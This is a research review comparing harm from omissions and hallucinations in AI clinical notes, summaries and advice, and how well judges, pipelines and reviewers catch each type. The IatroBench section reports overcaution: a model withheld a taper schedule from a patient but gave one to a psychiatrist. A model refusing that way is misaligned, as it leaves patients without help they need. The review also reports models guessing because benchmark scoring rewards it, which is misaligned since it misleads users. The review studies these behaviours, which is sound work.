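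*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes 18 experiments on notes from doctor-patient conversations, most of them mock consultations. GPT-4 wrote the notes, except in one experiment where clinicians did. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note for unsupported content and every sentence of the transcript for relevant content missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

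| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Share of errors that were major | 44% | 17% |
| Major errors per 100 sentences | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Across the 450 notes, there were 3.4 times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. Their per-sentence rates are almost equal because omissions are divided by the number of sentences in the transcripts, which averaged 110, while hallucinations are divided by the number in the notes, which averaged 29.

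A hallucination was 2.6 times as likely to be major as an omission, but omissions were nine times as common, so they accounted for more major errors per note. The likelihood that an error is major helps a reviewer decide how urgently to correct it. A hospital deciding whether to release the AI scribe needs the number of major errors per note.

Only 82 of the 191 hallucinations were fabrications. Another 56 were negations, where the note denied something that was true, and the rest gave unsupported causes or mixed up unrelated topics. Asgari and colleagues considered the negations the most worrying.

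The severity of omissions also depended heavily on the prompt. In one series of experiments, better instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to 0 and minor ones from 130 to 54, so the share that was major fell from 32% to zero. Applying the study's average share of 17% to the final version would have predicted nine major omissions. But having GPT-4 first extract a list of facts from the transcript backfired, raising major omissions from 24 to 47 and major hallucinations from 4 to 25.

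All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a company with its own note-writing product, and its senior clinicians made the final decisions about errors. This is a good reason to be cautious about the low error rates, but less reason to doubt that hallucinations were more often serious than omissions, since Draper and colleagues found a similar difference in seven scribes.

### Summaries of medical records

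Summaries of existing records don't show the same pattern. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 summarised 100 notes by emergency doctors, and a physician scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7. Omissions averaged 0.67 and invented details 0.42.

Many of the inventions were routine phrases, such as advice to return if symptoms got worse. Another 15 of the 48 filled gaps where identifying details had been removed from the notes, which wouldn't happen with complete records. One of these got the highest score in the study, a 6, because GPT-4 wrote that the patient's vertigo was probably due to a stroke when the actual diagnosis was a migraine.

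*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested notes that emergency doctors could use when transferring patients to a ward. The notes were generated by a version of Llama 2, which is now very old, and the first author was affiliated with the company Abstractive Health. Three physicians each rated the safety of 50 notes. In 13 of the 150 ratings, they judged that missing information posed a risk at the second-worst of five levels. In five ratings, they judged that invented information posed a risk, but no worse than a mild one.

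That seems to contradict Asgari and colleagues, but five is a very small sample. Of the 90 ratings in which missing information posed some risk, 13 (14%) were at the second-worst level. If inventions were just as likely to be that serious, there would still be a 47% chance of finding none in five.

*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with physicians using the records of 256 patients treated for acute poisoning at a Chinese hospital. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each used earlier notes to write the record of the senior physician's first ward round. Three emergency physicians compared these with the original records without knowing which were AI-generated.

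| Errors per record | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Fabrications | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Average harm per error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.32 |

The models omitted more than twice as much as the physicians but fabricated about as often. In the experiment by Asgari and colleagues, the clinicians also omitted less than GPT-4 but fabricated slightly more. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports a similar result for 292 pairs of Dutch summaries: the AI versions were less complete but about as correct.

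Zhu and colleagues didn't report harm by type, but their average harm scores are weak evidence that fabrications weren't much worse than other errors. Fabrications made up 20% of the physicians' errors and only 10% of the models'. If fabrications scored two points higher than other errors, the physicians' average should have been about 0.2 points higher than the models', but it was slightly lower. The evidence is weak because physicians' fabrications may differ from models'.

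The study's conclusions about harm are less reliable because its significance tests don't match its tables. It reports that high-harm records were significantly more common for the models (P = .02), but the counts of 5, 8 and 2 in 256 give a P value of about .16. It also reports no significant difference in average harm per record, although the published averages and standard deviations imply a clear difference, with the physicians' records safest. The examples of high-harm errors include omitted examination findings, an overestimated severity score and an order for too little nursing care, so they were not all of one type.

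### Advice to doctors

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) studied advice instead of notes. The revised 2026 version of its test, NOHARM, has 1,100 tasks, made up of 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists, plus ten variations of each. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, three times each.

An answer contains an error of omission if it leaves out an action the experts considered appropriate, and an error of commission if it recommends an inappropriate one. As with diagnostic errors, these categories don't correspond exactly to missed and invented evidence. For example, a bad recommendation can rest on correct facts.

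Wu and colleagues found that the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across the AI systems, and that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. They also calculated that if the doctor did nothing, 37% of cases would have potential for severe harm, more than with any system tested. Doing nothing involves no errors of commission, so it would score perfectly under a rule that counted only those errors.

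Their main score gives a mild error a weight of 1, a moderate one 8 and a severe one 24, and uses these weights in precision and recall:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{weight of appropriate actions recommended}}{\text{weight of all appropriate actions}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{weight of appropriate actions recommended}}{\text{weight of all rated actions recommended}}$$

Suppose a case has four appropriate actions with weights of 24, 8, 1 and 1. An answer that leaves out only the most important one has a recall of 10/34, or 29%. If it leaves out one of the least important instead, its recall is 33/34, or 97%. Without weights, both would have a recall of 75%. If the first answer also recommends one mildly inappropriate action, its precision is 10/11, or 91%.

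Recall was worse than precision for nearly every model. Wu and colleagues weighted severe errors 24 times as heavily as mild ones because the weights they chose gave a stable ranking of models, so a severe error doesn't necessarily do 24 times as much harm.

The large share of omissions also doesn't show that a typical omission is worse than a typical bad recommendation, because there may have been more opportunities to leave something out. Wu and colleagues add that their LLM judge was very strict and often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which models or doctors may have left out because the question didn't seem to call for them, even though the prompts in some tests asked for a complete plan.

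The researchers also ran a randomised trial in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases. Two cases allowed only conventional resources, two came with access to GPT-5.4, and two allowed any resource. Access to AI improved the plans, but the physicians often left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4. Adding all of its recommendations to the physicians' plans would have made them better than what either the physicians or GPT-5.4 produced. Human review can therefore introduce omissions as well as correct them.

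### Advice that models withhold

In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) tested whether models withhold medical information that patients need. The benchmark has 60 scenarios, and Gringras registered the hypotheses before the main run of six models. Mean omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 on a 0–4 scale, and mean commission harm ranged from 0.09 to 0.61 on a 0–3 scale.

Omission harm scored higher than commission harm for every model, but the two scales have different maximums. Mistral Large scored 0.86 for omission and 0.61 for commission, each about a fifth of its scale's maximum. Gringras also chose scenarios in which a cautious model was likely to withhold the right answer, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary medical questions.

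In one scenario, a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and can't see a new psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose in all five graded answers, although it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get a prescription. When the question seemed to come from a psychiatrist, it gave a schedule all five times. Two of those answers received a score for commission harm, so giving the schedule also carried a risk.

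Gringras suggests that training may penalize harmful statements more than harmful omissions. The results fit this explanation but don't test it. All five models in the main comparison gave more help to doctors than to patients, but the data didn't support the registered prediction that this gap would grow with the amount of safety training. The paired questions also differed in wording and clinical detail, not just in who was asking.

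Some of the omission harm came from empty answers. GPT-5.2 returned no text in 86 of its 600 answers, and 85 of these had reached the output length limit. An empty answer gets the maximum score for omission harm and none for commission harm. Excluding the empty answers reduces GPT-5.2's mean omission harm from 1.13 to 0.64.

The measured omission harm depends even more on the judge. Claude Opus 4.6, also one of the models tested, produced the main scores using a checklist of critical actions. Gemini 3 Flash scored the same answers with a different rubric. Across 767 answers, mean omission harm was 1.06 with Claude as judge and 0.15 with Gemini.

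Two physicians graded 100 answers using Gemini's rubric and agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other. Only seven of those answers also had a score from Claude, so this barely tests the main results. The agreement also doesn't prove that Gemini's scores are right, because the shared rubric limits the omission score to 1 if an answer gives the patient any workable next step. Under that rule, an answer that refuses to give a schedule and sends the patient to an emergency department is scored as doing little or no harm. The finding that omission does more harm than commission therefore depends largely on whether a referral counts as enough help.

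### Why the studies disagree

A conversation contains far more trivial detail than a medical record, which probably explains much of the difference between the studies of notes and those of summaries. A good note leaves out small talk and minor symptoms, so it isn't surprising that 83% of the omissions Asgari and colleagues found were minor. A doctor has already removed most of the trivia from an emergency record, so a fact missing from its summary is more likely to matter.

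Hallucinations also vary with the task. Asgari and colleagues found major hallucinations most often in the plan section of the note, where a false instruction can directly change treatment. Williams and colleagues also found many hallucinations in the plan, but these were often standard advice that a doctor might have given anyway.

When a model gives medical advice, the number of omissions counted depends on how complete the grader expects the answer to be. An AI scribe can omit only what someone said in the consultation, but a model giving advice can omit any useful test, warning or follow-up appointment. A grader who expects a full treatment plan will find many more omissions than one who expects only an answer to the question.

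Graders also disagree about the same text. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had a jury of five language models score the potential harm of 2,849 medical answers. One model's scores for informational harm, which includes invented and incomplete content, averaged 0.4 times the jury's mean. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) compares an LLM judge with clinicians' complaints about AI notes. The judge found unsupported content in 4.5% of sentences in the notes that clinicians had criticised for hallucination, but in 8.5% of sentences in the other notes. Missing facts were about equally common whether or not the clinician had complained about an omission.

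One way to compare error types more fairly is to judge them all by the same question. Under the rubric that Fox and colleagues used for scribes, graders judge how much an error would matter to the patient or the next clinician, whether the note omitted, fabricated or altered the fact. They are instructed to ignore how dramatic the topic sounds.

### The missing evidence on misattribution

No study found so far properly measures the harm of misattribution. Zhu and colleagues counted misattributed laboratory values as inaccuracies, along with wrong dates and copying mistakes, but didn't report harm for that category. Asgari and colleagues recorded 33 errors in a category for mixing up unrelated topics, but that category only partly matches misattribution.

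The closest measurement comes from Williams and colleagues, who called an error an inaccuracy if the correct information was in the original note. Inaccuracies had the highest average harm, at 0.70 out of 7, but there were only ten of them. Their average exceeded that of inventions by less than the standard error of the difference, which is about 0.4. Only some of the ten were clearly misattributions, such as two summaries that gave an interim plan as the final one. Others contradicted the source, for example by reporting a negative examination as positive.

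Misattribution can be dangerous. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians describe a draft that gave a patient their spouse's transplant history. Another draft included a discussion of a different patient's chemotherapy because a nurse had come in to ask about it. But these examples don't show how often such errors happen or how serious they usually are.

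A better experiment would compare different errors involving the same fact. Suppose a patient mentions that their mother has diabetes. One note could omit this, and another could misattribute the diabetes to the patient. A third could invent the same diagnosis for a patient whose consultation never mentioned diabetes. The second and third notes contain the same false diagnosis, so a doctor who reads only the note would probably treat both patients the same way. The misattribution also loses the true family history, which suggests it would be at least as harmful as the invention if nobody corrects the notes.

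### How well type predicts harm

Even within one task, an error's type is a weak guide to its harm. Asgari and colleagues found 370 major errors, of which 84 were hallucinations. A rule that required strict review only for hallucinations would cover 23% of the major errors, along with 107 minor ones.

Specific categories of error may predict harm better than broad ones such as omission. Omissions in notes are milder on average, but missing diagnoses are clearly an exception. In the scribe census, Fox and colleagues rated 52 of 53 findings about dropped diagnoses as highly important, compared with 33 of 42 about examinations recorded after a phone call.

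Sometimes the type of error depends only on the layout of the form. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe recorded one patient's prawn allergy as "nil known", which the researchers counted as an incorrect entry. If the scribe had left the field blank, they would have counted an omission. The false entry may be somewhat worse, because a blank field might prompt the next doctor to ask, but in both cases the allergy is missing from the record.

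The evidence on harm per error is even less consistent across tasks:

| Study | Task | Which type was worse per error | Which type caused more serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Notes from conversations | Hallucination | Omission, 286 to 84 |
| Williams and colleagues | Summaries of emergency notes | No clear difference | Too few to tell, 2 omissions and 1 invention |
| Hartman and colleagues | Handoff notes | Too few inventions to tell | Omission, 13 ratings to 0 |
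| Wu and colleagues | Advice to doctors | Not reported | Omission, over 80% |

The totals are more consistent, with omissions causing most of the serious errors wherever there were enough to compare. This depends on how common omissions are, so it may not hold for every system. The vision-enabled scribe, for example, made far more incorrect entries than omissions.

A hospital shouldn't apply a harm weight from a study of scribes to a system that gives advice. The weight may not even hold for another scribe, since in experiments by Asgari and colleagues, a new prompt changed the share of omissions that were major from about a third to none. If the hospital has enough clinicians to grade a sample of errors from its own system, counting the serious ones is more reliable than estimating their number from error type.

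## Whether people and automated checks catch each type

The harm from errors also depends on how often checkers catch them, which varies with what the check requires. Looking up a source is much simpler than comparing it with a claim or noticing that something is missing.

### Invented web addresses

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that AI systems cite as evidence. Their program requests each page and, if it doesn't load, looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A copy means that the page once existed and the link has died. If there is no copy, the program counts the address as invented.

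By this test, ten models answering research questions invented between 3% and 13% of the addresses they cited. About 10% of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent failed, but the archive check found that roughly two thirds of those led to pages that had once existed. It found no such pages for four other OpenAI models, so all of their failed links were probably invented.

All ten models are now old. The archive is also incomplete, so a real page that nobody archived counts as invented. This would make the rates too high, although Rao and colleagues describe them as lower bounds.

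They turned the test into a tool called urlhealth and let three models use it to correct their own citations on 435 questions.

| Model | Failed links without the tool | Failed links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

These figures slightly understate the problem. The tool couldn't classify 10–20% of the links, often because a site had a paywall or blocked automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified links in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share holds for each model, another 1–2% of all links were dead. The study's detailed breakdown also lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as probably invented. That is three times the headline figure, perhaps because the breakdown includes addresses that the model proposed and later dropped.

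The tool also works only if the model acts on its results. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the check but kept proposing addresses that had already failed it. 48 invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

A model could also pass the tool's check by replacing an invented address with the address of a real page on roughly the same topic, which would turn an invention into a misattribution. The study measured whether links worked, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

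### References with the wrong details

Academic references are harder to test because some parts can be right while others are wrong. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked references from ten models against three scholarly databases. His program gives up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. It counts a reference with at least 80 points as confirmed and one with fewer than 65 as invented.

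Suppose a model gives the exact title and year of a real paper but names the wrong authors. The reference scores 80 and passes. If the year is wrong too, it scores 60 and the check labels it invented. Both references are misattributions by the definitions used here, so the check passes the first and mislabels the second.

The program also flags some real references. A model with web search rechecked 75 references that the program had classified as invented and found that 8 were real. Such errors are tolerable in a research tool that can recheck its results, but they would make the program's flags a poor basis for banning an author from arXiv for a year.

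Wrong details are fairly easy to correct once a program knows which paper the model meant, because publishers keep the right details on record. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with web search for the reference details of 931 real papers. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were fully correct. If errors in the nine fields were independent, about 20% of the references ($0.836^9$) would have been fully correct. The errors cluster, partly because a model sometimes gave the details of a different paper, which made the title, authors and journal all wrong. After the models revised their references against the publishers' records, 78.3% were fully correct.

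There is no such record of whether a paper supports a claim. Rao and colleagues cite a checker that judged this with 84% accuracy, but it needs access to the paper.

### Finding a missing line

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 language models could identify missing lines when given a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to code. A simple program can do this by comparing the two versions line by line. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F-measure of 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the code.

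The researchers also tested whether three of the models could find lines inserted from Harry Potter, rather than lines deleted. All three scored about 99.5% on the poems. When the poems had lines deleted, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8% and GPT-4.1 mini 30.2%.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier parts of a text. The model computes a vector called a key, $k_i$, for each token (a word or part of a word). It then compares a query vector, q, with every key. Leaving out a scaling factor, token i gets the weight

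$$a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}$$

The attention weights add up to 1 across the tokens in the text. An inserted line has keys, so it can receive a large weight, but a deleted line leaves no keys in the copy. To detect the deletion, the model has to find the line in the original and then establish that nothing in the copy matches it.

To test this idea, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% and Llama's from 40.2% to 62.1%. The gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because a marker that shows where to look would help a human reader too.

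The models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing. If the same is true of clinical notes, a note that omits only an allergy will be harder to check than one with large gaps.

All of these models are well behind current ones, and a model that can run code could now solve the task by comparing the two files. That comparison wouldn't work for a consultation and a clinical note, because a good note leaves out small talk and rewords the rest.

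### One error per note

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues tested whether LLM judges (language models that check other models' work) can find omissions in clinical notes. They built 500 pairs of notes, each made up of a clean note and a copy with one error. In 298 pairs the copy is missing a fact, and in 202 it has an added or altered one.

Removing a fact from a clinical note was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of the attempts to remove a fact completely, 44% failed, mostly because some trace of it remained or the note no longer read naturally.

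The eight judge designs cover every combination of three two-way choices. A judge checks only whether the transcript supports the note, or also whether anything important is missing from the note. It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10. It answers once, or it answers eight times and a program combines the answers.

The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which a judge scores the flawed note lower than its clean version, counting each tie as half. For example, one design scored the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and tied the two notes in 63%, so its paired discrimination was 0.27 + 0.63/2, or about 0.585. The ranges quoted earlier, 0.79–0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50–0.63 for omissions, are the eight designs' results on this measure. The main results combine additions and alterations, so they don't show whether judges catch misattributions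 as often as inventions.

A hospital has only one version of each note, so it needs to know how often a judge flags flawed notes and how often it flags clean ones. A judge that checked only whether a note's content was supported, and gave one yes-or-no answer, flagged 84.0% of notes with added or altered content, 9.6% of notes with an omission and 8.9% of clean notes. For omissions, this is barely better than flagging notes at random. When prompted to check for missing information as well, the judge flagged 40.3% of notes with an omission, but also 31.8% of clean notes.

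Rewording the prompt didn't solve the problem. Fox and colleagues also tested a judge from their company's product, whose prompt said that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line didn't help. Telling the judge to report important omissions raised the share of omissions it flagged from 13.1% to 25.6%, but it still flagged 12.1% of clean notes.

### Listing the facts first

An omission gives the judge nothing in the note to point at. The remedy is to replace the open question "is anything missing?" with a list of specific questions, in four steps:

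1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the facts that matter clinically. A typical consultation has about 39.
2. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest.
3. The judge looks for each fact in the note and marks it as present, partly present or absent. A further check looks again at the facts that seem to be absent.
4. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

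The open question about a penicillin allergy becomes "does this note record the penicillin allergy?", which the judge can answer by looking for it.

Fox and colleagues found a second method by accident. They had tried to improve an ordinary judge with an optimiser, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. With the optimiser's best prompt, the judge had to list the facts and then check them. It performed badly because it could not reason before answering, but the same prompt worked once it could.

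| | Four-step pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer gets | The missing fact and its importance | A score below 10 |

The list alone explains only about a third of the pipeline's advantage. An ordinary judge's paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634 when the researchers gave it the list but still asked for one overall score. With a separate verdict on each fact, it was 0.786.

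The final rule for flagging a note also affects how many omissions are caught. One missing fact among 38 barely changes the share of facts that a note covers, so this share can hide a missing allergy, just as an overall error rate can. The share averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. In a test on part of the data, a cut-off on this share caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same verdicts and the same rate of false alarms.

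The pipeline and the procedure that created the test notes both start from a list of facts, which may inflate the pipeline's results. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. But the physician was also the study's lead author, and nobody outside the team has assessed whether the planted omissions are real documentation failures.

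Real notes are also harder to check. The researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from their scribe census. Of these, 87 had a confirmed omission and 174 were notes in which the census had found nothing. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with an omission and 22.4% of the others. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms are probably omissions that the census missed. With a stricter cut-off chosen on these notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% and 5.2%. A hospital would therefore have to set the cut-off on its own notes instead of using one from the benchmark.

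### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both methods fail when a note is missing the main statement of a fact but mentions the fact elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four (7%), which is about the same as its false-alarm rate.

It is debatable whether these are omissions, because the definition used here requires missed evidence to be absent from the output, and these facts are still in it. Excluding the 57 notes raises the pipeline's catch rate from 24.6% to 30.5% and the single prompt's from 36.9% to 44.1%. But the surviving mention is nearly always under a different heading, and a doctor who reads only the allergy list won't see an allergy that appears only in the plan. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of the note separately, which would treat these errors as misplaced facts.

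### Human reviewers

People may not share the judges' weakness. In a study by Biro and colleagues that Fox and colleagues describe, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of objective errors.

An earlier example assumed that clinicians catch 30% of omissions and 80% of inventions. Under that assumption, the scribe that mostly omitted facts left twice as much uncaught harm as the one that mostly invented them. If clinicians catch 30% of both, each scribe leaves 14 units of uncaught harm, and the error total is a fair guide to that harm. This supports using a single error rate, but the evidence comes from one study of messages, and "objective errors" may not match inventions exactly.

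*For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard for reviewers to catch because they have to notice what is missing. The two views are compatible if physicians in the message study also missed many visible errors, for example because they had no source document to check against. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source found 50.4% of omissions.

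Reviewers may also come to rely too much on an automated checker, a tendency called automation bias. They may follow a wrong alert, or overlook a problem because the checker raised no alert. The second risk is the bigger worry for omissions, since today's checkers don't flag most of them.

Suppose 20% of notes lack an important fact and the hospital uses the four-step pipeline. By Bayes' rule, about 69% of the notes the pipeline flags will have an omission, so its flags are worth reading. But 16% of the notes it doesn't flag will also have one, which is only slightly below the original 20%, so the absence of a flag is little reassurance that a note is complete.

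Suppose also that clinicians catch 30% of omissions without help and correct every one that the pipeline flags. If they read unflagged notes as carefully as before, the combined catch rate is 1 − 0.754 × 0.7, or 47%. If they become careless and catch only 10% of the omissions in unflagged notes, the rate is 32%. If they stop reading unflagged notes, it is 25%, which is lower than the 30% they catch without the pipeline.

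### AI systems that review other AI systems

A second language model may not be an independent check. Fox and colleagues repeated part of their test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which comes from a different developer than their main judge. Its paired discrimination was 0.96 for added or altered content and 0.68 for omissions. They also describe a study outside medicine in which models reviewing answer lists caught inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones.

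The two methods that work tend to miss the same cases. The pipeline flagged an omission in 59 of 112 consultations and the single prompt in 77. If their failures were independent, using both would have missed every omission in about 17 consultations, but it did so in 28. Some consultations may have had subtler omissions, so this doesn't prove that the models share a flaw.

A reviewer that tends to miss one type of error can also mislead a developer who uses it to improve a product. Suppose that in 100 notes, an AI scribe leaves a fact out of 10 and adds something false to another 10. A new version leaves a fact out of 20 and adds something false to only 5. The simple yes-or-no judge would flag about 16 notes from the old version and 13 from the new one. The new version would look better even though it produced 25 flawed notes instead of 20.

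Another risk is that a model used both to write the note and to list the facts may treat a detail as unimportant and omit it from both. No later step can then find the omission. A list from a different model, or from a clinician for a sample of consultations, would help show whether this happens.

### How a new check changes the ranking

The type of error that gets through most often depends on which check a hospital uses:

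| Check | Notes with added or altered content flagged | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main judge, support only, yes or no | 84.0% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, support and completeness, score | 90.9% | 19.9% | 2.1% |
| Four-step pipeline, on part of the data | 15.0% | 20.6% | 2.1% |

The pipeline is bad at finding inventions because it checks only for facts that should be in the note, and adding a false statement doesn't remove any of them. Its 15.0% figure for inventions is based on only 3 notes out of 20, so the true figure could easily be higher than its figure for omissions.

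If someone corrects every error in a flagged note, the yes-or-no judge lets through 90.4% of omissions and 16.0% of additions and alterations. If all errors are also equally harmful, an average omission leaves 5.7 times as much uncaught harm as an average addition or alteration. With the pipeline alone, an average omission leaves slightly less uncaught harm than an average addition or alteration. With Gemini, it leaves 8.8 times as much. Gemini catches more errors of both kinds than the yes-or-no judge, but the ratio is higher because Gemini lets through so few additions and alterations.

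Running the yes-or-no judge alongside the pipeline would clearly help, but omissions would still be about five times as likely to get through if the two checks fail independently. A rule that gives omissions extra weight should therefore state which check the weight is based on. When a hospital changes its checker, it has to measure the catch rates again, including those for errors the new checker doesn't target.

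## Calibration and the trade between inventing and missing

A checker looks for errors in a finished note. An AI system can also avoid some errors by leaving out uncertain statements, but this turns one type of error into another. Suppose an AI scribe assigns a 70% probability to each of ten relevant statements and is well calibrated, so about seven of them are true. Including all ten puts about three false statements in the record, while leaving them all out omits about seven true ones.

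As with the doctor's decision whether to treat, the better choice depends on how much harm each error does. If an average invention leaves harm $w_I$ after review and an average omission leaves $w_O$, the scribe should include a fact when its confidence p satisfies

$$p > \frac{w_I}{w_I + w_O}$$

If 30% of omissions and 80% of inventions are caught, as assumed earlier, and all uncaught errors do equal harm, the cut-off is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7), or 22%. If all errors count equally, whether or not they are caught, it is 50%. A developer who minimises the total number of errors has therefore chosen 50%, perhaps without noticing.

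### When guessing pays

Most tests of language models set a much lower cut-off for answering. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute such guesses to developers tuning models to do well on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

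A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

"I don't know" scores zero, so answering pays only when this is positive, which means $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, set $L/(1+L) = t$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

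For a threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). The expected score from answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points at 80% confidence and −0.2 points at 70%. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for a threshold of 90%.

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out essentially the same rule decades earlier, for machines that read printed characters. A machine should reject a character when the probability that its best guess is right is below 1 − d, where d is the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error. With a penalty of 3, "I don't know" scores one point less than a right answer, and a wrong answer scores four points less. So d is 1/4, and the machine should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

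Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. Otherwise, a model can't distinguish an exam that rewards guessing from a request for advice on how many people a lift can carry. A good model should guess freely when the stated penalty is 0 and mostly avoid guessing when it is 9. They call this behavioural calibration, and a tester can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across several penalties, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

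Calibration has another meaning in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, which is about models trained only to predict text. Such a model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to pieces of text match how often they occur. When asked to continue "she was born on", it will produce a plausible date even if the right one was not in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in that data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But later training can teach a model to decline to answer, so neither result means that a finished product must invent facts.

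### The price of "I don't know"

In the 2026 version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues measured the downside of declining to answer. They gave four models 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test, then tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and says "I don't know" if they disagree.

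They reported each model's score with no penalty and with a penalty of 1. The first score is the share of right answers, and the difference between the two is the share of wrong ones, so the exchange is easy to work out:

| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after | Wrong answers avoided per right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1.9 |
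| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 4.3 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 3.3 |

Judged by accuracy alone, the safeguard made every model worse. But if a wrong answer loses more than about half a point, the safeguard improves the score even for Gemini, which had the least favorable trade between inventing and missing. The ratios come from rounded scores and the models are no longer current, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the effect.

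When the questions stated the penalty, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, it did so by choosing the better of two answers instead of declining. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question. They were badly overconfident at those penalties even though the questions stated them.

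### AA-Omniscience

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test that penalises guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, software and other fields. The models answer without documents or search tools, under instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each answer as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a).

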